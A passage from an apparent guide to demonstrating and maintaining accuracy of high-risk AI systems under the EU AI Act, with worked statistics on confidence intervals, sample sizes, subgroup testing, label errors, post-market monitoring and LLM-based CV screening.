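For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.95 and n = 200, the formula gives (0.9596 ± 0.0317) / 1.0192, an interval from 91.0% to 97.3%. The maker has not shown that sensitivity is at least 95%, since a tool with a true sensitivity of 92% could plausibly have produced the same result. A release gate needs only a lower limit, so the one-sided 95% limit can be used, which is 91.8% with z = 1.645.

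Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), called the Wald interval. It works badly for small samples and high scores. If a tool finds all of 20 melanomas, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations in which nominal 95% Wald intervals sometimes contained the true value less than 60% of the time. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared interval methods on 12 medical classification tasks with 19 models each. For classification accuracy, the Wilson interval was the most reliable on very small samples, and the Wald interval again did poorly.

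The Wilson formula applies to simple proportions such as sensitivity, specificity and precision. For the F1 score, a provider can use bootstrapping, which draws thousands of new samples from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score for each one. The spread of these scores gives the interval. But if the test set contains no photographs from older cameras, the new samples won't either, and the interval will be too narrow for a clinic that uses those cameras.

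Many published evaluations give no confidence interval. In an informal search, Anglin found that fewer than half of the articles reporting such metrics for language models gave any measure of uncertainty. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) reports that 39.1% of 46 papers gave no measure of uncertainty and only one gave confidence intervals. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from a leading 2023 conference. Over 80% claimed that a new method beat the others, but only 13% of the classification papers backed this with a significance test. The researchers estimated that the claim had a more than 5% chance of being false in 86% of the classification papers.

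Developers who also sell medical AI in the United States already have to report confidence intervals when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration for approval. The AI Act doesn't mention confidence intervals, but a provider would probably need one to meet a "probabilistic threshold".

### How many positive cases?

The required number depends mainly on the distance between the system's true performance and the threshold. Let p₀ be the threshold and p₁ the true sensitivity. By the normal approximation, the number of positive cases is:

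n = (z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With z_α = 1.645, a system whose true sensitivity is only at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. With z_β = 0.84, a system with the higher sensitivity assumed in the calculation has an 80% chance of passing (80% power). For a threshold of 95% and a true sensitivity of 97%, n = (0.359 + 0.144)² / 0.02², or about 630 positive cases. The tool would pass if it found at least 608 of them.

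With the original 200 cases, the same tool would have to find 196 to pass, which it would do only about 28% of the time. A tool may therefore fail a test only because the sample was too small.

These are positive cases. If the maker tests people at random and 1% have melanoma, it needs about 63,000 people to obtain 630 melanomas:

| True sensitivity | Positive cases needed to show at least 95% | People tested if 1% are positive |
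|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2,740 | 274,000 |
| 97% | 630 | 63,000 |
| 98% | 250 | 25,000 |

The maker can test on fewer cases by declaring a lower figure. The tool with a true sensitivity of 97% needs only about 83 positive cases to demonstrate a sensitivity of at least 90%. Declaring 90% is acceptable only if that threshold is defensible for the task.

Another way is to collect positive cases separately, for example from hospital archives, and measure specificity on a different sample. The maker then has to calculate precision using the real frequency of melanoma. It must also check how the archive cases were chosen, because advanced melanomas are easier to find than the early ones that screening is meant to catch.

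*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives a simpler formula that uses only the variation expected at p₁. In this example it gives about 450 cases, but a tool tested on 450 cases would pass the Wilson limit only about 65% of the time. The sample-size formula should match the interval used to decide the result.

### When the test finds no failures

Suppose testers unplug a sensor from the ward monitor 300 times, and it alerts a nurse every time. The failure rate, r, could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Solving (1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives r = 0.99%, so the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

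If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 / n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%, and bringing it back below 1% takes 473 trials in total, with no further failures.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers used ten patients and unplugged each one's sensor 30 times. If the alarm either always works or always fails for a given patient, for example because of how the software was set up at that bed, the 300 trials give only as much information as ten. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

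The true figure usually lies somewhere between 1% and 26%, but a test without failures can't show where, because there is no pattern of failures to study. Testers can address this by spreading the trials over many patients, sensors and wards. If that is impossible, it is more cautious to count patients instead of trials.

### Small groups and many comparisons

In the earlier melanoma example, the tool found 176 of 180 melanomas on light skin and 14 of 20 on dark skin. The Wilson intervals are 94% to 99% for light skin and 48% to 85% for dark skin. They don't overlap, so 20 cases are enough to reveal a serious problem. But 20 cases are far too few to rule one out, because even if the tool had found 19 of them, the interval would run from 76% to 99%.

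Testers can fix this by including more people from small groups than their share of the population, then correcting the overall figure. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of melanomas on light and dark skin, and the system detects 97.8% of those on light skin and 70% of those on dark skin. The plain average is 83.9%, but weighting the two figures by their real shares of 90% and 10% gives a sensitivity of 95.0%. Test cases should normally occur in natural proportions, and the weights restore those proportions in the overall figure.

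Testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. Suppose a tool's sensitivity is exactly at the threshold in each of 20 groups, and each test has a 5% chance of a lucky pass. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A provider that advertises only the groups that passed will often make a false claim.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each group would have to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. A less strict correction, which André and colleagues used for 3,078 tests, limits the expected share of false findings among all positive findings.

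No correction for multiple tests is necessary if the system must pass every test before release, because a lucky pass in one group can't compensate for a failure in another. But with 80% power in each of 20 independent tests, a system that deserves to pass them all would do so only about 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,400 positive cases in each group instead of 630, for a tool with 97% sensitivity and a 95% threshold. Few providers can collect that many, so it may be more honest to declare a lower threshold for each group than a strict one that the data can't support, and to record the reason in the file.

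### Several cases from one patient

Photographs of the same patient resemble one another, so a tool that misses one melanoma is more likely to miss the next. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

B is the number of cases per patient, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between patients. Suppose the 200 photographs come from 50 patients with four each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is then 1.9, so the 200 photographs give as much information as 200 / 1.9, or about 105, independent ones. The interval widens from 91.0–97.3% to 89.0–97.8%. Anglin found that when there are few patients, the interval needs a further correction for their number.

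Treating related test cases as independent can reverse a conclusion. Hong and colleagues tested a model that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from phone sensors, using hundreds of recordings from each of 25 people. It scored 0.774 on a version of F1, against a benchmark of 0.755. The lower confidence limit was 0.766, above the benchmark, when they treated all recordings as independent, but 0.74, below it, when they grouped the recordings by person. In their simulations with strongly related cases, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the grouping often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time.

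Hong and colleagues recommend grouping the data at the highest level at which the cases are independent. If results vary between hospitals, that level is the hospital. A test on 10,000 patients from three hospitals then contains only three independent units, which is too few to predict much about results at a fourth hospital with any of these formulas.

### Errors in the labels

A correct answer counts as an error if the test label is wrong. Suppose 2% of the people labelled as having melanoma are healthy. A tool with a true sensitivity of 97% that clears 95% of healthy people would have a measured sensitivity of 0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 5%, or 95.2%, which reduces its margin above the 95% threshold from 2 percentage points to 0.2.

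Labelling errors do much more damage when positive cases are rare. If 100 of 10,000 people have melanoma and doctors wrongly label 1% of the 9,900 healthy people as ill, the test set has 199 people labelled as having melanoma, 99 of them wrongly. The same tool finds 97 of the 100 real cases and flags about 5 of the 99 mislabelled people, so its measured sensitivity is 51% instead of 97%.

Even well-known test sets contain many labeling errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a new set of human labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 of the study's main classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabeled. "Hard" test sets built from images that models get wrong can therefore collect labeling errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that label error rates in test sets derived from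 ImageNet are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in the original.

Correcting label errors affects results differently from one test set to another. For one such hard set, Guo found that corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by about 1 point and moved leading models by up to two places. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that corrections substantially changed the ranking of systems that turn questions into database queries. *RePOPE* (2025), which covers whether models recognise objects in images, found that measured recall rose and precision fell, while the rankings stayed roughly the same. A provider therefore can't assume that label errors lower every score a little.

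The remedy is to have at least two experts label each case without seeing the system's answer, and to settle their disagreements by a written rule. The provider should then recheck a random sample to estimate how many errors remain. Most of the wrong labels are among the system's failures, but rechecking only those cases removes errors that count against the system and leaves those that count in its favour, which unfairly raises the score. Guo also advises model developers to report accuracy on the corrected labels next to the original figure, so that an assessor can see how much the corrections changed the accuracy.

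### Using the same test set again

When a provider tests many versions and releases the best, luck can raise that version's score considerably. Suppose 20 versions all have a true sensitivity of 95% and make independent errors on 200 positive cases. The best will score 97.6% on average. Real versions of one product make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the ordinary confidence interval does not account for it.

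Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect with 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 variants, then compared choosing the best on the test set with choosing it on separate data. Choosing on the test set raised scores on every benchmark, but often by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data were split. The ranking of models barely changed. This is reassuring for researchers choosing between models, but it helps a provider less, because Article 15 requires the provider to declare the accuracy level itself.

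The risk grows when developers see detailed results. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback included separate scores for several tasks, the final entry came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback was only a combined score. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. Still, a test harness that sends developers a full breakdown by group and condition gives them similarly detailed feedback.

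The best remedy is a final test set that the provider uses only once, after all development decisions, to measure the declared figure. An outside party can hold this test set. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't access.

A provider that can't collect fresh data for each test can reuse the same data and limit what each test reveals. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes releasing only the decision to accept or reject a version, and dividing the permitted error among all possible histories of decisions. In a simple form of this idea, each new version depends only on the earlier decisions, so five successive tests allow for at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible versions. Testing each at 5% / 31, or 0.16%, keeps the total risk of a false pass below 5%. In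 the melanoma example, this raises the number of positive cases needed from 630 to about 1,540, compared with 3,150 for five fresh sets.

### How to word the declared figure

A provider that declares a figure should also state the metric, the number of test cases, the uncertainty interval, the people and conditions tested, how it treated cases without an answer, and when it collected the data.

| Wording | Problem | What the test supports |
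|---|---|---|
| "95% accurate" | Doesn't say which metric | "Found 190 of 200 melanomas (95%)" |
| "Finds at least 95% of melanomas" | The interval starts at 91.0% | "Finds at least 91%, with 95% confidence" |
| "Works for all skin types" | Only 20 cases on dark skin, 6 of them missed | "Found 14 of 20 on dark skin (70%; interval 48% to 85%)" |
| "Always detects a loose sensor" | No failures in 300 trials is not proof of a zero rate | "Failure rate below 1% under the tested conditions, with 95% confidence" |

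A full statement for the melanoma tool might read: "In 2027 we tested version 3.1 on one photograph each from 200 adults with melanoma, examined at 40 general practices with cameras A, B and C. It detected melanoma in 190 (95.0%; 95% confidence interval 91.0% to 97.3%). We counted photographs for which the tool gave no answer as misses. We have not tested the tool on children or with other cameras." The figures for dark skin belong directly below, because a reader who sees only the 95% would greatly overestimate how well the tool works for those patients.

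The interval describes the tool's long-run rate among similar patients, and a single deployer's results will vary more. Even if the true sensitivity is exactly 95%, at a clinic with 50 melanoma patients a year the tool will miss six or more of them in about one year out of 26. The instructions should explain this, because otherwise the clinic may mistake normal variation for a fault in the tool.

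## How is the evidence kept valid after release?

Test results describe one version of a system at one time. After release, hospitals buy new scanners, employers change what they look for, and providers release new versions. In Paul and Nandy's trial, the share of a financial chatbot's answers that were invented more than doubled over three weekly rebuilds of its document collection.

### What "consistently" could mean

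Article 15(1) requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues note that Article 12 uses the word "lifetime" instead. The two words may mean the same thing, or "lifetime" may cover only the years in operation, while "lifecycle" runs from design to decommissioning. The difference matters little in practice because the Act exempts systems still in development, unless someone tests them in real-world conditions.

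Nolte and colleagues suggest assessing "consistently" by the variance of a metric over time, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Low variance would count as consistent performance. They add that some variation is unavoidable and that the tolerable amount depends on the context.

Variance alone can be badly misleading. Suppose four scan products must each find at least 90% of tumours, and their makers measure sensitivity every quarter:

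| Product | Sensitivity in six quarters (%) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating | 93, 92, 94, 93, 92, 94 | 93.0 | 0.67 |
| Always poor | 85, 85, 85, 85, 85, 85 | 85.0 | 0 |
| Slowly declining | 94.0, 93.6, 93.2, 92.8, 92.4, 92.0 | 93.0 | 0.47 |
| Improving | 91, 92, 93, 94, 95, 96 | 93.5 | 2.92 |

The product that always fails has the lowest variance, and the one that keeps improving has the highest. The declining product looks steadier than the fluctuating one, but at its present rate it will fall below 90% in a year and a half.

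Variance also depends on the size of the test. If a maker tests on only 100 tumours each quarter and the true sensitivity is always 93%, chance alone gives the results a variance of about 6.5, which is higher than for any product in the table.

Accuracy can also decline without falling below a threshold. In an example from AESIA's *Post market monitoring guideline* (2025), three successive tests give an accuracy of 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2%. All are well above the minimum of 98%, so only a history of results reveals the trend. But the trend may be due to chance. If each test had 500 cases, these figures would mean one, two and four errors, too few to show that accuracy has changed.

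A more useful reading of "consistently" requires every declared metric to stay above its threshold in every period, overall and for each declared group. It also requires the provider to investigate any decline too large to be due to chance.

### Duties after release

The main duty is post-market monitoring under Article 72. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether the system still meets the requirements, including those in Article 15. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risks.

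The provider must also write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Commission must instead adopt guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to Annex III systems. Providers will therefore have to draft their plans before they see the template. Makers of products under Section A of Annex I can include the monitoring in the plans that their sector's law already requires, if this gives equivalent protection.

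| Duty | Who | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor performance (Article 72) | Provider | The system's whole lifetime |
| Keep automatic logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months |
| Watch the system in use and suspend it if it presents a risk (Article 26) | Deployer | Without undue delay |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Within 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread harm or disrupted critical infrastructure |
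| Correct, disable or withdraw a system that doesn't comply (Article 20) | Provider | Immediately |
| Keep the technical documentation and declaration of conformity (Article 18) | Provider | Ten years |

A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the maker of the scan software would report a death after a missed tumour under the medical device rules. Providers that the AI Office supervises report to it.

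Article 73 also affects the test harness, because a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hamper a later search for the cause. Engineers who repair a fault immediately could breach this rule unless they have kept a working copy of the faulty version.

The deployer holds most of the data needed for monitoring. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider of risks and incidents, but it doesn't clearly oblige a supermarket chain to report how its new employees performed. A provider that needs this information should require it in the sales contract.

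### When does a change need a new assessment?

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The recruitment tool would need to go through internal control again, and the scan software would have to go back to the notified body. According to AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*, assessing a medical device in Spain used to take 6 to 12 months on average and now takes up to 18. A maker that retrains every quarter would have six newer versions ready in 18 months.

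The word "affects" is hard to apply, because almost any retraining changes accuracy a little. *Recital 128* is broader still, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. But the recital also refers to the established concept of substantial modification in EU product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) summarises the definition in the Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules, under which a modification is substantial only if, among other things, it creates a different hazard or raises the level of risk. On that reading, a retrained model that is slightly better in every respect would not need a new assessment. The *Blue Guide* also lets a manufacturer reuse tests of anything the modification did not affect.

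Schnurr describes several borderline cases for a recruitment tool. A retailer might apply a tool assessed for entry-level jobs to all its jobs, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu. Lowering the cut-off involves no new code or data, but it changes who gets an interview. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject. Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and don't count, as the guidance for medical software already does.

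Until then, the best protection is to plan changes in advance. The European Commission's text of Article 43 contains an express exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined the changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Other systems can rely on the definition itself, since a planned change isn't an unforeseen one. For the recruitment tool, the plan might read:

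- Every quarter, we retrain the model on the last twelve months of applications, for the same types of job and the same countries.
- The inputs, the type of model and the intended purpose stay the same.
- We release the new version only if it meets every threshold in the register, overall and for each group.
- If it fails, customers keep the old version.

Schnurr calls the breadth of this plan a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment means fewer later ones. But a plan that allows retraining "on any suitable data" would give an assessor nothing to check, and the provider could hardly claim to have foreseen the results.

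Planned changes can still cause problems in other systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set alarms on the ward, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under its change plan and improves its accuracy for elderly patients. If the recalibrated system rates 20% of patients as high-risk instead of 30%, a third of the patients who used to get tight alarm limits get loose ones. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but the ward system may miss more emergencies. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but the maker of the ward system can only do this if it knows that the other system has changed.

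### A retrained model that is better on average

Routine retraining can improve a model's average while harming one group. Suppose the recruitment tool must shortlist at least 85% of qualified applicants, overall and in each age group. Its maker tests the old and the retrained version on the same 2,000 qualified applicants:

| Group | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 1,408 of 1,600 (88%) | 1,472 of 1,600 (92%) |
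| 50 and over | 352 of 400 (88%) | 332 of 400 (83%) |
| All | 1,760 of 2,000 (88%) | 1,804 of 2,000 (90.2%) |

The overall figure rises by 2.2 percentage points, but the figure for older applicants falls below the threshold. Comparing the two versions applicant by applicant gives a better indication of whether that drop is due to chance than comparing the older group's 95% confidence intervals, which overlap (84% to 91% before and 79% to 86% after). If the retrained version rejects 30 older applicants whom the old one shortlisted, and shortlists 10 whom the old one rejected, the two versions disagree about 40 people. If both were equally good for this group, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

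Under the plan above, this version never reaches customers. If the plan had allowed any retraining that raised the average, the maker could argue that it had foreseen the change and needed no new assessment. The version would still fail the requirement, because a system must comply with Article 15 even when a planned change needs no new assessment.

### Maintaining the tests

The test set also needs maintenance, but every change makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Version 4.2 of the scan software found 744 of the 800 tumours in test set CT-5, and its maker could handle later changes to the set as follows.

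**Every change should be tested against the previous version.** Version 4.3 finds 748 tumours, four more than 4.2. It finds 19 that 4.2 missed but misses 15 that 4.2 found, which the totals don't show. A radiologist should look at those 15, because they may all be of one kind.

**Refresh the data and rerun old releases.** After two years, hospitals have new scanners, so the maker collects a new set, CT-6, also with 800 tumours. It then runs both versions on both sets:

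| | CT-5 | CT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Version 4.3 | 93.5% | 92.0% |

Version 4.3 is better than 4.2 on both sets, but the new scans are harder, so comparing only 4.2 on the old set with 4.3 on the new set would make the software look one point worse. The rerun also matters for hospitals that still use 4.2, because its lower confidence limit on current scans is 88.7% and the test no longer supports the declared sensitivity of at least 90%. The maker can rerun 4.2 only if it has stored a copy that still works.

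**The maker should retire exposed cases.** A case is exposed once developers have seen it or used it in training. Suppose engineers opened 40 of the CT-5 tumours while looking for a fault, and version 4.2 had found all 40. Without them, its score is 704 of 760, or 92.6%. The maker should record the reason for each removal, because it could otherwise easily raise the score by removing cases the software gets wrong.

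**Incident cases belong in a separate test set.** This set holds the scans in which hospitals reported missed tumours, and every later version must pass it. If the maker added 20 of these scans to CT-5 instead, the score for version 4.2 would fall from 93.0% to 90.7%, though the software had not changed. A later version that fixed only those 20 would seem to improve by 2.4 points. Developers have also seen these scans, so the maker needs new scans of the same kind to show that the repair works for other patients.

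**Each metric should have a version number.** If doctors decide that a mark counts as correct within 5 mm of a tumour instead of 10 mm, sensitivity will fall. The maker should recalculate the scores of earlier releases from their stored outputs, so that the whole history uses one definition.

### What drift detection can show

After release the provider sees inputs and outputs at once, but often not the correct answers. Drift detection compares recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period, such as the original test. Banks often use the population stability index, which sorts the values into bands and adds up the differences:

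PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the share of cases in a band during the reference period, and a is the share now. Suppose the recruitment tool used to give 50% of applicants a low score, 30% a middle score and 20% a high one, and the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%. The index is 0.05 + 0 + 0.08, or about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 require action, so this shift is worth investigating. The rule is only a convention and doesn't account for the number of cases.

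Such monitoring works well in AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump, which normally makes about 45 predictions a minute. When the pump suddenly makes 3,640 in a minute, the system alerts its supervisors. The alarm catches a serious fault, but it would not detect wrong predictions made at the normal rate.

Drift and accuracy can also change independently. If more applicants come from another region but write similar CVs, the inputs change and accuracy may stay the same. If the employer starts to require a forklift licence that the tool doesn't look for, accuracy may fall sharply while the CVs and scores look the same as before. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to measure accuracy, but accuracy may have fallen even if there was no alarm.

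Improvements in metrics need checking too. AESIA warns that metrics can improve without any change to the system, because people adapt their inputs to it. Applicants who learn which words raise the tool's scores will score higher without being better qualified.

Too many alarms are a further risk. If a provider tests 50 inputs every day and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff will get two or three false alarms a day and soon start to ignore them.

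### Accuracy when outcomes are late or missing

The correct answer is sometimes known only long after the decision. A bank that counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within twelve months can't fully judge its January 2029 loans until January 2030. Until then, it can compare them with earlier loans at the same age. If 1.2% of January's loans have gone bad after three months, against 0.8% of the previous year's loans at that age, the bank has an early warning. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short here, because a bank that deletes January's predictions in July can't later compare them with the outcomes.

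Other correct answers become known only if someone checks for them. Suppose the scan software examines 20,000 scans in a quarter, marks 600 and clears 19,400. Radiologists check every mark and confirm 280 tumours, but the number of tumours among the cleared scans is unknown. To estimate it, the hospital can have radiologists read a random tenth of the cleared scans, or 1,940. If they find 3 tumours, the software has missed about 30 in total, and its estimated sensitivity is 280 / 310, or 90%.

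That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three tumours. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 6 to 88, which puts sensitivity between 76% and 98%. Reading more scans narrows the range, and so does reading a larger share of the scans the software nearly marked, as long as the calculation gives each scan the right weight.

A decision can't be checked against its outcome if it prevents that outcome, as when a system rejects a job applicant or denies an employee a promotion. For promotions, AESIA recommends that the personnel department assess a control sample of employees by hand, as it did before it had the system. The provider can then compare the two sets of decisions. This shows whether the system departs from human practice, but the human decisions may also be wrong. If the company records how promoted employees perform afterwards, it can at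 least compare the results of both methods.

### Feedback loops

Missing outcomes do more damage when the system learns from the outcomes it observes. Suppose a bank's credit tool retrains every month and rejects applicants from any occupation with an estimated repayment rate below 85%. Taxi drivers actually repay 90% of their loans, but the tool has data on only 50 of them, 10 of whom defaulted. It estimates a rate of 80% and rejects all taxi drivers. The bank then makes no more loans to them, so retraining never corrects the estimate.

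Ordinary monitoring won't reveal the mistake, because the bank has outcomes only for the loans it approved, and those are going well. The mistake can also easily happen by chance. Eight defaults among 50 loans push the estimate below 85%, and a group that repays 90% of its loans will have eight or more defaults in 50 about 12% of the time. A bank with 40 such occupations would wrongly exclude about five of them.

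One remedy is to approve a few rejected applicants at random. If the bank lends to 50 taxi drivers a year and 45 of them repay, the estimated repayment rate rises to 85 of 100 after one year and 130 of 150, or 87%, after two. About five borrowers a year would default, or ten if the tool was right. Defaulting harms the borrowers too, so the bank should keep these loans small.

AESIA describes the same loop in a system that retrains on the employees it helped to promote. AESIA proposes training on the employees whom the personnel department promoted by hand. That breaks the loop, but it can't remove the department's existing prejudices.

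The special rule on feedback loops in Article 15(4) applies only to systems that continue to learn. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed models may also have to address feedback loops under the general duty in Article 15(1), because a model's outputs can change the people it later assesses. For example, someone who is refused a bank loan may borrow from a much more expensive lender and be a worse credit risk the following year.

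In policing, the system's output also determines where new data come from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the software sends 60% of patrols to the first. If officers record offences in proportion to the time they spend in a district, 60% of the records will come from there, and a model retrained on those records will reproduce the original split. The provider may find this hard to detect, because Article 72 doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by the police. The provider would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

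## What changes when the system is built on a large language model?

Suppose the software firm rebuilds its recruitment tool around a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The firm doesn't train the model. For each application, the tool sends a prompt containing the CV, the job description and written instructions to the model on another company's servers. The model returns "shortlist" or "reject" and a short reason.

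Article 15 still binds the firm, because it is the provider of the high-risk system. The company behind the language model only supplies a component. Most large language models count as general-purpose AI models, which have their own chapter in the Act, but nothing in that chapter requires the supplier to make its model accurate enough for hiring.

### What the firm can demand from the supplier

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the supplier must keep two sets of documentation. The set for authorities includes the model's evaluation results. The set for firms that build on the model must give them a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the number of parameters and the origin of the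 data. The list does not include performance results, so an authority investigating the recruitment tool may see test results that the firm has never seen.

Suppliers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are exempt from both sets unless the model poses a systemic risk. When a supplier is exempt, the firm can at least run and examine the model itself.

The firm can ask for more information if the supplier has signed the European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Signatories promise to supply what a firm needs for compliance, normally within 14 days, subject to trade secret protections.

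The firm can also use the written agreement under Article 25 to get information from its supplier, and the 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of components the agreement covers. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) suggests that, for Article 15, suppliers could share a component's average performance, how much it varies between uses and over time, what makes it deteriorate, how they tested it, known faults and vulnerabilities, and updates. In his reading, a supplier may refuse requests that aren't necessary for a specific duty, but the firm can ask for more information when the component has a greater effect on the system's risks. For example, wide-ranging questions would be justified if a model makes almost the whole hiring decision.

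Schnurr also wants suppliers to be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, and to owe information only to direct customers. Article 25(4) contains neither limit. Both would suit large suppliers, and the supporters of his project include Microsoft, which sells access to models. But the second limit does reflect a practical problem, because a firm that buys access through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's developer. That firm should require the cloud company to obtain the answers.

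A stricter rule applies if an employer turns a general chatbot into a screening tool and so becomes the tool's provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended, requires the chatbot's provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The chatbot's provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

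### The same CV, a different answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random, with likelier words picked more often. The same CV can therefore pass on one run and fail on another. Many suppliers offer a setting that removes the random choice, but small differences in how their servers do the arithmetic can still change an answer.

Suppose the firm tests the tool on 200 qualified applicants and runs each CV ten times. The tool shortlists 160 of them every time, 20 in half of the runs, and 20 never. Its average sensitivity is (160 + 10 + 0) / 200 = 85%. Let pᵢ be the share of runs in which the tool shortlists applicant i, and assume these shares would stay the same over many more runs. The variation then has two parts:

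- Between runs: the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 20 × 0.25 / 200 = 0.025.
- Between cases: the variance of pᵢ, which is (160 × 1² + 20 × 0.5²) / 200 − 0.85² = 0.1025.

With n applicants and k runs each, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured and true sensitivity) is √((0.1025 + 0.025 / k) / n).

| Test | Answers collected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 applicants, 1 run each | 200 | 2.5 points |
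| 200 applicants, 10 runs each | 2,000 | 2.3 points |
| 800 applicants, 1 run each | 800 | 1.3 points |

Running each CV nine more times hardly improves the estimate, while adding 600 applicants halves the error. A tester who treated the 2,000 answers as 2,000 separate applicants would calculate a standard error of only 0.8 points and report a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

Repeat runs have other uses. On the same 200 CVs, a single run will usually score between about 83% and 87%, so if a release gate compares only one run of each version, a chance difference can easily look like an improvement. Repeats also identify the 20 applicants whose result is equally likely to go either way. If the tool ran every CV five times and passed any split result to a recruiter, it would catch about 94% of such cases, at five times the running cost. Removing the randomness would give each of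 these applicants the same result every time, but that result would be just as arbitrary.

### Wording, layout and order

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much a CV's presentation affects LLM screening. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, some clearly better qualified than others, and wrote each CV in five forms: bullet points, a wordier version, continuous prose, text polished in the style of an AI assistant, and text with errors typical of PDF extraction. A program rejected any version that lost a required fact or added an unsupported skill.

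Six open models scored each CV separately, and the scores determined which of two candidates ranked higher. Changing the form of both CVs changed the outcome in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. The model that most often ranked the stronger candidate higher did so 78.1% of the time, but its ranking still changed in 29.6% of comparisons.

These models have only two to eight billion parameters and are much weaker than those a firm would buy today. The count also includes changes from a tie to a narrow lead, which are less serious than reversals. On the other hand, the researchers changed both CVs in a pair in the same way, whereas in real hiring a polished CV competes against a plain one.

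The firm can add such rewritten CVs to its typing-error test. It can also add cases with known answers, because a consistent system can still be inaccurate. In the study, a simple keyword search changed its verdict in only 4% of comparisons but put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time.

The format of the instructions can matter even more than the format of the CV. One model ranked the stronger candidate higher 28.7% of the time with plain-text instructions and 57.6% of the time with the chat format its developer had tuned it for. A test harness must therefore send exactly the prompt that the product sends.

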